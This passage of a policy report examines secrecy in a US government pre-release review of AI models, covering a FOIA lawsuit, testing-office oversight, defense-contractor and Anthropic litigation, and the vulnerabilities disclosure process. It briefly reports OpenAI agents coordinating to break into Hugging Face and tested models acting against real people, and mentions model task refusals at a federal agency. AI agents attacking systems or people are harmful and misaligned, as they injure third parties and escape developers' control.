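ONCD replied that it would need more than the usual 20 working days "due to limited resources". Protect Democracy sued on September 1, before the 20 days had passed, because none of the agencies had agreed to speed up its request. The case, *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director* (No. 1:26-cv-03064), is before the federal district court in Washington.

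Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argued that records released after a long lawsuit would come too late to be useful. New models were already going through the review, and California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal rules. The legal protections for companies that share data with GOLD EAGLE were also due to expire on September 30, and Congress had to decide whether to renew them. A senior official had said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without those protections.

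The nonprofit Protect Democracy did not ask for the classified tests or the threshold for coverage. Its *Complaint* (2026) points out that the June order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and that in August a White House official described the framework as unclassified.

The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the science office had produced its first 132 pages of records by September 15, nearly all of them redacted. He learned little from them except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were involved in the discussions. In a court filing the same day, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the documents identifying trusted partners, the terms that AI companies had received for joining GOLD EAGLE, and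 the legal authority for both programs.

### The refusal of October 30

ONCD answered for all four agencies on October 30. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld them in full, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government supplied an index describing each record and the reason for withholding it.

| Withheld record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
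|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," dated July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (another law requires secrecy), 5 (privileged government communications) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners, June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. The government may not have violated that agreement, because agreements of this kind usually set a date for processing records, and Protect Democracy's own proposed schedule had let the agencies justify withholding records instead of releasing them.

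Although the records are secret, the index confirms that the framework exists, that it is only seven pages long, and that officials had a version dated the day before the deadline. It also supports the press reports that the government decides who gets early access to a model, because Bot Mutiny describes the 28 messages as identifying partners "cleared" for early access.

The earliest message is from June 25, the day before OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners and the Commerce Department let listed organizations use Mythos 5 again. The latest is from September 17, five days before OpenAI and Anthropic released new models. The index does not include the models' names, so the timing may be a coincidence. But officials were clearing partners at least five weeks before they had a finished framework.

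The only document the government pointed to on legal authority was the draft order of May 24, written three days after Trump called off the first signing. If no other legal analysis exists, that may be because a president needs little authority to invite companies to cooperate. Clearing a company's customers one by one is harder to describe as an invitation, and the index lists no separate record explaining what law allows it.

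### How strong the exemptions are

The national security exemption would be the hardest to overcome, because judges usually defer to agencies about what would harm security. The government predicted "grave damage" in its letter. But the exemption protects only properly classified information, and the official's remark in August casts doubt on whether the framework qualifies. A judge would want to know whether officials have classified the framework since then or the remark was careless.

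The government's argument for using the exemption for other secrecy laws looks weaker for the framework. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information that companies share about cyber threats, but the framework is a procedure that the government wrote.

The privilege for internal deliberations has a similar problem, because it generally protects advice given before a decision, not the resulting policy. The government also claims a privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. That claim is weaker because officials went over the framework with several AI companies.

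The business exemption fits the 28 messages much better. The government says it derived the lists of trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies submitted, and most companies keep such lists private. But Anthropic announced some of the organizations that got Mythos Preview in April, so the exemption probably can't justify withholding every name.

As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds. If Protect Democracy contests them, the judge can read the records in private and order the release of any part that is not exempt. If the judge read the records, someone outside the executive branch and the companies would have seen the framework, even if the government won.

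### Why there is little to sue over

A FOIA requester can sue simply because an agency refused to hand over records. But a plaintiff challenging the review itself, or an order like the one against Fable 5, has to show that the government injured it in a way that a court can remedy.

*Legion LegalTech v. United States* (No. 1:26-cv-02225) challenged the Fable 5 export order. Legion filed the case on June 23, and the Commerce Department withdrew its remaining controls a week later. When Protect Democracy listed its legal authorities on September 1, it cited Legion's complaint but no decision in the case.

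After the withdrawal, the government could argue that the case was moot, meaning that no live dispute remained for the court to decide. Customers could use Fable 5 again, so a court order lifting the controls would change nothing. Legion could reply that an agency should not escape review by withdrawing an order it is free to repeat. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit over the No Fly List after the government had taken him off it, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back for the same reasons.

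BIS's chief, Jeffrey Kessler, warned in July that his office could still act against developers who ignore the review, and his warning would support that argument. But Legion would have to show a real prospect of losing access again itself. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. That leaves claims that the department violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. Lawyers' doubts about whether using a hosted model is an export would support the second claim, but courts rarely accept claims of that kind.

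Outsiders have even less to challenge in the voluntary review. An analysis published by Mondaq, a legal commentary site, suggests that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, but there is still no order for a judge to overturn.

Protect Democracy wrote that courts "cannot review action they cannot identify". For example, if a security company wanted early access to GPT-5.6 and didn't get it, the company would have to prove in court that an official had kept it off the list, because OpenAI made the offers. The best evidence would be in messages like the 28 that the government is withholding.

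OpenAI had little reason to sue, so the FOIA suit has become the main case about the review, although even a complete victory would only produce documents.

### Who the testers answer to

In its November story, the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked officials at CAISSI, as the testing center was by then called, to report informally to one of its offices. The AP's sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics told the AP that the administration might change or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the center more attention and money.

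The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about CAISSI, and it neither confirmed nor denied the new reporting line. It replied that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" (he prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence") and had asked his science and technology advisers for a report on risks.

A White House official had been more open with The Information a month earlier. According to Reuters's summary of that report, the official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center about six months before that. The White House was involved in running CAISI by around April, before the June order and the halt to the center's reports.

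In April the administration also removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer attributes this partly to hostility toward Anthropic, where he had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the director of NIST has been filling in.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary imposed the export order on Anthropic, so it never had the independence of a court or an outside auditor. The new arrangement is more worrying because it gives one office so much control. ONCD asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 and refused the FOIA request, and its head, Cairncross, is one of the officials who halted CAISI's reports. If he also supervises the testers, he can influence both what they conclude and who can read it.

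There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. Closer contact could improve decisions. In June the officials who shut down Fable 5 seem to have given little weight to CAISI's favorable view of its safeguards, and testers who worked beside those officials might have had more influence. But outsiders could judge the effect of closer contact only if they could compare what the testers found with what the White House decided.

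Records of the testing would still be subject to FOIA if the testers moved to ONCD or the science office, because both are agencies under that law, according to Protect Democracy. But the move could make the records easier to withhold, because staff who work directly for the president's advisers have a better claim to the presidential communications privilege.

### Congress and the states

Members of both parties have objected to the secrecy. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 26 about the reported halt. He supported the NSA's part in testing but argued that CAISI's published findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He asked the two officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

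Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on August 13. He asked why officials had removed the center's leaders, taken down the documents about its testing agreements and blocked its reports, and requested answers by September 1. Both letters focus on Chinese models, and neither includes a question about what CAISI found in unreleased American models or whether any developer changed a model as a result.

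A letter from an individual member of Congress has no legal force. A committee can issue a subpoena, but the majority party usually controls that decision, and Khanna is in the minority. Hearings have produced more information than letters have. At one in July, Kessler confirmed that the export order had skipped interagency review.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want to make testing compulsory. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in an Energy Department testing program before releasing a model, and would fine those that don't at least $1 million a day. Under such a law, officials would no longer have to promise companies secrecy to get access to their models. The law would still need rules on publication, because officials could keep the results of compulsory tests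 secret too.

Trump has preferred to rely on promises from AI companies. The Associated Press reported that in September 2026 he asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and that his administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

State law requires companies, but not federal agencies, to disclose some information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer could meet that last requirement by mentioning government testers, as OpenAI and Anthropic have often done in their system cards. The law does not specifically require the developer to disclose what officials asked for or whether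 it agreed.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks. They will have to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. These reports would not reveal a White House request to delay a model, because such a request is not a safety incident.

State legislators are also working without knowing the federal rules. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) includes a declaration that Josh Becker, a California state senator, gave in support of the FOIA suit. If California sets a testing standard that conflicts with the federal framework, developers may be the only ones able to see the conflict, and most of them don't have to disclose it.

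### What secrecy protects

Because the review is voluntary, confidentiality is part of what the government offers in return for access. A developer that hands over an unreleased model reveals its launch plans and the model's abilities and weaknesses. OpenAI would have been unwise to show UK AISI its prototype safeguards in 2025 if a competitor could get the same material with a records request. If officials disclosed too much, companies could stop cooperating, and the government would know less about the next dangerous model.

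Confidentiality also makes engineers and testers more candid. Engineers are more likely to point out a weakness in their own product if they don't expect it to appear in the news. Testers who know their report will affect a company's share price may soften it, or spend their limited time defending each sentence.

Some of the information would be dangerous to publish. A working jailbreak is useful to criminals until the developer blocks it, and similar jailbreaks may keep working on other models afterward. If the NSA published its classified tests, developers could train their models to score well on them. Foreign governments could also use the threshold to work out which kinds of hacking the agency considers difficult.

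Publishing even a list of trusted partners can do harm. A foreign intelligence service could use it to learn which companies have a model that the public can't use, and then attack the one with the weakest security. The unauthorized access to Mythos Preview in April makes this a realistic concern.

These are good reasons to protect test questions, unrepaired flaws, model weights and the names of some partners, but they don't explain why the government withheld all 60 pages, including everything about how the review works. Outsiders need to know more about the procedure when the tests themselves are more secret. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute complained that there is "no visibility" into who is shaping the framework. Officials could disclose that without publishing any test questions.

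### What the government could publish

Once a model is on sale, its launch date is no longer a secret and its developer has had time to repair the flaws that testers reported. At that point the government could publish a page or two with:

- the name of the model and the developer, the dates on which officials got access and finished testing, and the agencies that took part
- the legal basis for anything officials asked the developer to do, or a statement that they were making a request
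- whether officials sought a change, a delay or a smaller group of users, and what the developer did about it
- how many trusted partners got early access, the criteria for choosing them, and whether officials rejected anyone.

SecureBio published the dates of its work on GPT-6.2 Astra, a weakness it had found and OpenAI's repair. These details would not help someone attack a hospital. The American and British institutes published much longer reports in 2024, and both developers kept working with them afterward.

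Companies and testers have also described actual attacks in detail. On August 26, about six weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident, as Protect Democracy pointed out to the court. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day. They used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how some 1,200 AI agents coordinated on a message board, and found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Britain's AI Security Institute published an account of the incident in which models it was testing acted against real people and organizations, even though the episode embarrassed the institute.

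Publishing outcomes would have the most serious drawback. A developer that refused a request to delay a model would look reckless if the model later caused harm, and it might decline the next review to avoid that risk. Officials could instead publish yearly totals, such as how many models they reviewed and how many requests developers refused. Because only a few developers take part, readers might guess which one had refused, but they would at least know that refusals happen.

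The government would still need to redact some details, and SB 53 has a workable rule. When a California developer publishes documents, it may remove trade secrets or information that would endanger security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

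## Comparison with how the government oversees defense contractors

The Pentagon keeps much about its weapons secret, but it can't move a major weapon into full production until an independent test office has reported on it to Congress. No law requires a comparable report before an AI company releases a model. The main reason for the difference is that the Pentagon buys the weapons, so it can set conditions that companies must accept to get the work.

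### Where the government's power over contractors comes from

A company that wants to handle classified information needs a facility clearance under a federal regulation, 32 CFR part 117. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company. The company must disclose foreign ownership and influence, get its key managers cleared, and appoint people to run security and watch for insider threats. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency inspects the company from time to time and can revoke the clearance, which would end the company's classified work.

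Defense contractors agree to security rules in their contracts. One standard clause, FAR 52.204-2, commits the contractor to the rules for classified work. Another, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires the contractor to protect sensitive unclassified data, report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it, preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days, and give Pentagon investigators access on request. By comparison, Anthropic's June 2026 promise to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks has no deadline.

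Officials also decide whether to accept the goods. The usual inspection clause in fixed-price contracts, FAR 52.246-2, lets them test a product in the factory as well as on delivery, and reject it or demand repairs if it does not meet the contract's requirements. Once they accept it, they can generally reverse that decision only for hidden defects, fraud, or gross mistakes that amount to fraud.

For major weapons, 10 U.S.C. 4171 also requires operational testing, or trials by military users under realistic combat conditions. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, whom the Senate confirms, must approve the test plan. Afterward the director reports on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon may not decide to go beyond low-rate initial production, the early batches meant partly for testing, until the defense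 committees in Congress have that report. The manufacturer's employees may not help conduct the tests, except in roles they would also fill in combat.

Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty of more than $14,000 for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Whistleblowers can bring cases on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. In March 2025 the contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million over its cybersecurity. It had reported a score of 104 on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. An outside consultant later put the score at −142, and the company did not correct its report for almost a year.

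### The F-35: nearly 1,000 aircraft before the decision

Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter shows how much these rules can achieve. The Pentagon began ordering low-rate production batches in 2007. Formal operational testing started in December 2018, and officials hoped to decide on full-rate production in 2019. But the test plan included 64 simulated missions against air defenses that no test range could reproduce, and the simulator was not ready.

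Meanwhile, the test office's annual report for fiscal year 2020 listed 871 unresolved deficiencies in the F-35, ten of them in the most serious category. Pilots did not finish the simulated missions until September 2023, and the office completed its final report in February 2024. Its annual report that winter found that American F-35s were available to fly only about half the time, against a target of 65%, and that the fleet's reliability and upkeep fell short of the services' expectations.

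On March 12, 2024, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, William LaPlante, approved full-rate production anyway. Section 4171 allowed this because it requires a report but doesn't require it to be favorable. By then Lockheed had delivered more than 990 aircraft classified as low-rate production, including 141 in 2022.

The testing requirement thus delayed a formal decision for more than four years but did not stop production. But it gave Congress a record of the faults from an office that neither Lockheed nor the F-35 program controlled. Legislators could have funded fewer aircraft, and they knew about the faults when they chose not to.

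The Pentagon put more direct pressure on Lockheed Martin by refusing delivery. In July 2023 it stopped accepting new F-35s because the software for a major computer upgrade was unfinished. Lockheed kept building aircraft and parked them. Deliveries resumed a year later with software fit only for training, and the Pentagon withheld about $5 million per aircraft until the jets were ready for combat.

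Even this pressure had limits. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that all 110 aircraft Lockheed delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days. The program still paid the company hundreds of millions of dollars in performance fees.

### The same questions for an AI consultation

| Question | F-35 | Pre-release consultation on an AI model |
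|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | The Pentagon and allied governments | Mostly businesses and the public; some agencies also buy access |
| Who owns the product? | The government owns each aircraft it accepts, though Lockheed controls much of the technical data | The developer |
| Who may refuse delivery? | Contracting officials, for any aircraft that does not meet the contract | Each customer, for itself only; the June 2026 order gives officials no power to refuse a public release |
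| Who reports to Congress? | The test office, before the full-rate decision and every year; GAO also audits the program | Nobody has to report before a release |
| What does a false statement cost? | Triple damages and penalties on false claims, and possibly prosecution or a ban on new contracts | Possibly prosecution; the False Claims Act applies only if government money is involved |

Officials can test a system better when the government owns it. The Air Force can fly its own F-35s for years and keep finding faults. But CAISI depends on developers for access to the models it tests, and if a developer withdraws that access, officials can test only the version that ordinary customers use.

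Even when a consultation is voluntary, a separate criminal law, 18 U.S.C. 1001, punishes willful and material false statements to federal agencies with up to five years in prison. But prosecutors must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false, and the law offers whistleblowers no share of the proceeds. California's SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. None of these laws requires a developer to disclose an embarrassing result that officials have not asked about.

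The reporting rule would be the easiest part of weapons oversight to apply to AI. A similar law could let a developer give a new model to a limited number of partners, but bar a general release until an independent tester had reported to Congress. This would delay the release without giving officials the power to veto it. Judging by the F-35, such a law would also need a firm cap on early access, because otherwise a developer could keep adding partners until nearly everyone who wanted the model had it.

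### Why the comparison is imperfect

When the government buys an F-35, acceptance rules protect it from paying for a bad product. The public release of an AI model is not a government purchase. A purchasing contract would also do little for someone whose hospital is hacked with the help of a model, because that person is usually not the developer's customer. Rules for products that can harm bystanders, such as the certification of airliners, are a closer comparison.

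A manufacturer that dislikes the Pentagon's contract terms can also decline the work and sell something else. If officials applied the same conditions to every public release of an AI model, an AI developer could avoid them only by leaving the market. That would be a licensing system, which Congress would have to authorize.

Contractor oversight has weaknesses too. The Pentagon reported in 2022 that mergers since the 1990s had reduced its main aerospace and defense contractors from 51 to five. Officials who have only one supplier for a fighter jet can delay payment but can't easily cancel the contract. They may also hope to work for that supplier later. GAO found that 14 large contractors employed more than 1,700 former senior and acquisition officials in 2019.

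AI testing has similar weaknesses. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and many of the people who know how to test them have worked for one of those companies.

Independent testing offices can also lose staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the operational test office from 94 people to 46. The law still requires the office to report to Congress, but a smaller office can watch fewer tests. CAISI is in a weaker position because no statute requires anyone to wait for its findings.

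### Anthropic as a defense contractor

Anthropic's work for the Pentagon allows a more direct comparison. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), officials vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 they awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. Anthropic answered questions but did not run or supervise the tests.

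The Pentagon could reject a model that failed, a power CAISI lacks, but only for its own systems. Anthropic could still have sold that model to other customers.

This relationship ended in a dispute over terms of use. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets on its own. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

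On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. This was a much clearer threat than anything on record about GPT-5.6, because an official with legal powers named the demand, the deadline and the consequences.

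Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, and he signed the formal determination on March 3. His under secretary, Emil Michael, had written the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about the contract language: "I think we are very close here."

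### Two laws and two lawsuits

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Both laws require the secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

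The first court rulings conflicted. In March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California blocked the designation under the older law and Trump's order to the agencies. She wrote that if officials were worried about the chain of command, the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). On April 8, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. It contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the prospect of judges managing military technology during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

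While defending the designation, the government gave up much of Hegseth's public ban. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, published by the law firm Wiley, reports that government lawyers told the California court that military contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They said the designation under the older law did not even stop a contractor from using a general license for Claude to write software for a national security system.

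### The August ruling for Anthropic

On August 27 Judge Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a hearing before acting, and gone beyond what the older law allowed. Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of an adversary, and the record did not show that officials had considered any milder measure. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the decision.

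The memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might corrupt a future version. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon tests every new version and that the record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss such a change.

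She also cited the Mythos consultations against the government, which offered no evidence to explain why it would collaborate on that model with a company it considered an intolerable risk. The briefings were not themselves binding, but they helped Anthropic win in court.

Lin set the designation aside and granted a permanent injunction. The Pentagon could still end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and choose another supplier.

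Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, had supported the government in the other case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a crucial supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". That uncertainty is a good reason for a military to avoid a supplier, but it doesn't by itself justify Trump's order to agencies that have nothing to do with warfare.

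### The September ruling for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. A dispute over an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

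The D.C. Circuit majority held that a company can "manipulate" its product without meaning any harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's explanation that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but noted that the military needs new versions of Claude and that Anthropic trains each one. They also accepted Hegseth's "clean break" as an alternative to examining every contractor's uses of Claude.

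Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that the law targets deception and subversion. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She warned that under the majority's reading, the company that replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The courts' rulings conflict partly because the two laws are worded differently, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. But the courts also disagreed about the Constitution. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them, while the D.C. Circuit found that they had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. The D.C. Circuit also held that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic first and let it respond afterward.

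The two courts judged somewhat different conduct. Lin reviewed Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on any business with Anthropic, which are hard to explain as a choice of supplier. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, a narrower step that the refusal of a contract term explains fairly well. Still, the majority relied heavily on thin evidence. The task refusals in the California record came from a commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude in the overseas operation.

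### Where the case stands

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on November 20.

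Anthropic has won against one designation and remains subject to the other, though courts could still change either outcome. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider boycott.

### What contract leverage can and can't do

The wider boycott was a larger financial threat to Anthropic than losing the Pentagon agreement, which was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", mostly because other companies would stop buying from it. It has since warned investors that government actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

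Despite the Pentagon's pressure, Anthropic kept both restrictions and released Fable 5 to the public while the FASCSA designation was in force. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, but by April the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos.

The September ruling does not clearly let the Pentagon punish a developer for skipping a pre-release review. FASCSA concerns the risk that someone will manipulate a product the government uses, and declining to submit a new model for testing is not obviously manipulation. The ruling is a greater threat to the safeguards developers build into their models. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling turns a law against foreign espionage into a potentially coercive tool of federal purchasing. CCIA is a technology trade association that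 backed Anthropic in court, but its concern follows from the majority's reasoning. If openly training a model to refuse certain tasks can count as manipulation, a developer that wants Pentagon business has a reason to remove those safeguards.

Giving the government more power as a buyer would not reliably make public releases safer, because a customer uses its leverage to get the product it wants. The Pentagon wanted a model with fewer limits on its use, while the officials who reviewed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 wanted stronger safeguards.

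## Comparison with how the government decides whether to disclose software flaws

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is the US government's procedure for deciding which software flaws to disclose. Some agencies want software companies to fix every flaw, while others want to keep a few secret so that they can break into foreign networks. "Equities" here means the interests an agency has at stake. The process covers zero-day flaws, which the software's maker doesn't yet know about. As in the AI consultations, officials weigh technical secrets in private, and a bad decision can hurt people who had no say in it. But the VEP dates from 2010 and has a published charter, so there is a longer record to judge it by.

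### How the rules became public

The government kept the VEP's existence classified for its first four years. In April 2014 researchers revealed Heartbleed, a flaw in software that many websites use to encrypt traffic, and Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the spy agencies, denied this and, to support its denial, disclosed that the government had a review process "biased toward responsibly disclosing" such flaws, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

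In *Heartbleed*, Michael Daniel (2014), President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, listed nine questions he asked when an agency wanted to withhold a flaw. The law professor Jack Goldsmith (2014) called Daniel's statement admirable in *Thoughts on White House Statement on Cyber Vulnerabilities*. But the process had barely operated until then. Daniel later told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA reviewed flaws, without the other agencies the policy required.

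The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, requested the policy under the Freedom of Information Act in May 2014 and sued in July. The government at first removed every reference to "offensive" use of flaws. EFF recounts that the government argued that even admitting to such use could seriously damage national security, then admitted to it in January 2016. Courthouse News reported that in March 2016 a judge read the document in private and let the government keep the remaining redactions, including the names of some offices involved.

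The lawsuit over the AI review framework has begun in much the same way, with the government predicting "grave damage" from disclosure. EFF's earlier case is a reason to be skeptical of that prediction, because the government eventually made the admission it had called dangerous. If Protect Democracy's case moves at the same speed as EFF's, the public will read the framework in early 2028.

The first Trump administration published a new charter on November 15, 2017. By then the government had lost control of classified hacking tools, and others had used them in large attacks (The Washington Times, 2017).

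### How a flaw moves through the process

A flaw must be newly discovered and not publicly known to enter the VEP. The 2010 policy, released as the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015), applied to flaws that agencies or their contractors found, and to those that companies or allied governments passed on. Agencies generally could not tell outsiders about such a flaw before the review. Under the 2017 charter, the steps are:

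1. **Submission.** The agency that finds a flaw describes it to the secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or withholding it.
2. **Notice.** The secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies. They have five days to report whether the decision would affect their work.
3. **Discussion.** Experts from the agencies with a stake try to agree on a recommendation.
4. **Decision.** The Equities Review Board decides by consensus, or by majority vote if its members can't agree.
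5. **Appeal.** An agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
6. **Follow-up.** If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to disclose it. If the board withholds the flaw, it reconsiders every year. When officials learn that criminals or foreign governments are exploiting a withheld flaw, the board has one business day to decide whether to disclose it.

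The board can also compromise by telling only selected organizations about a flaw, limiting how agencies exploit it, or letting the vendor know by "indirect means", which the charter does not explain.

Ten departments and offices have seats: the Defense Department (including the NSA and Cyber Command), the CIA, ODNI, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy and the Office of Management and Budget. Nobody from outside the executive branch takes part. Civil liberties groups objected to this when the 2010 policy came out.

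Daniel's nine questions cover how widely people use the vulnerable system, how much harm an enemy could do with the flaw, and how likely someone else is to find it. They also cover how badly the government needs the intelligence, whether it could get that intelligence another way, and whether a patch is possible. The charter adds the risks to relations with industry and other countries if the government's knowledge of the flaw came out. It favors disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. It does not assign weights to these considerations, so two boards could reach opposite decisions from the same answers.

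Katie Moussouris, who once led security strategy at Microsoft, told Zero Day that there is no reliable formula for calculating the risk. Even Microsoft struggles to work out which medical devices or banking machines contain a vulnerable piece of its code, and the board presumably knows less.

Agencies do not have to submit a flaw to the board if they bought it under a nondisclosure agreement or got it from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. They must still report these exclusions to the board's chair and tell the other members how many there were. The exemption for purchases is a large gap because sellers ask for nondisclosure agreements when they want to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption therefore covers some of the flaws that other hackers are most likely to have.

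### What the figures leave out

In 2015 the NSA reported that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. The rest included some that vendors had fixed before the NSA notified them, so the agency deliberately withheld fewer than 9%.

The NSA did not reveal how long it had used the flaws before disclosing them. It could exploit a flaw for five years, then report it and count it as disclosed. The percentage of flaws disclosed also counts a trivial flaw the same as one that allows access to every Windows computer, and it leaves out any flaw the NSA never put through the review.

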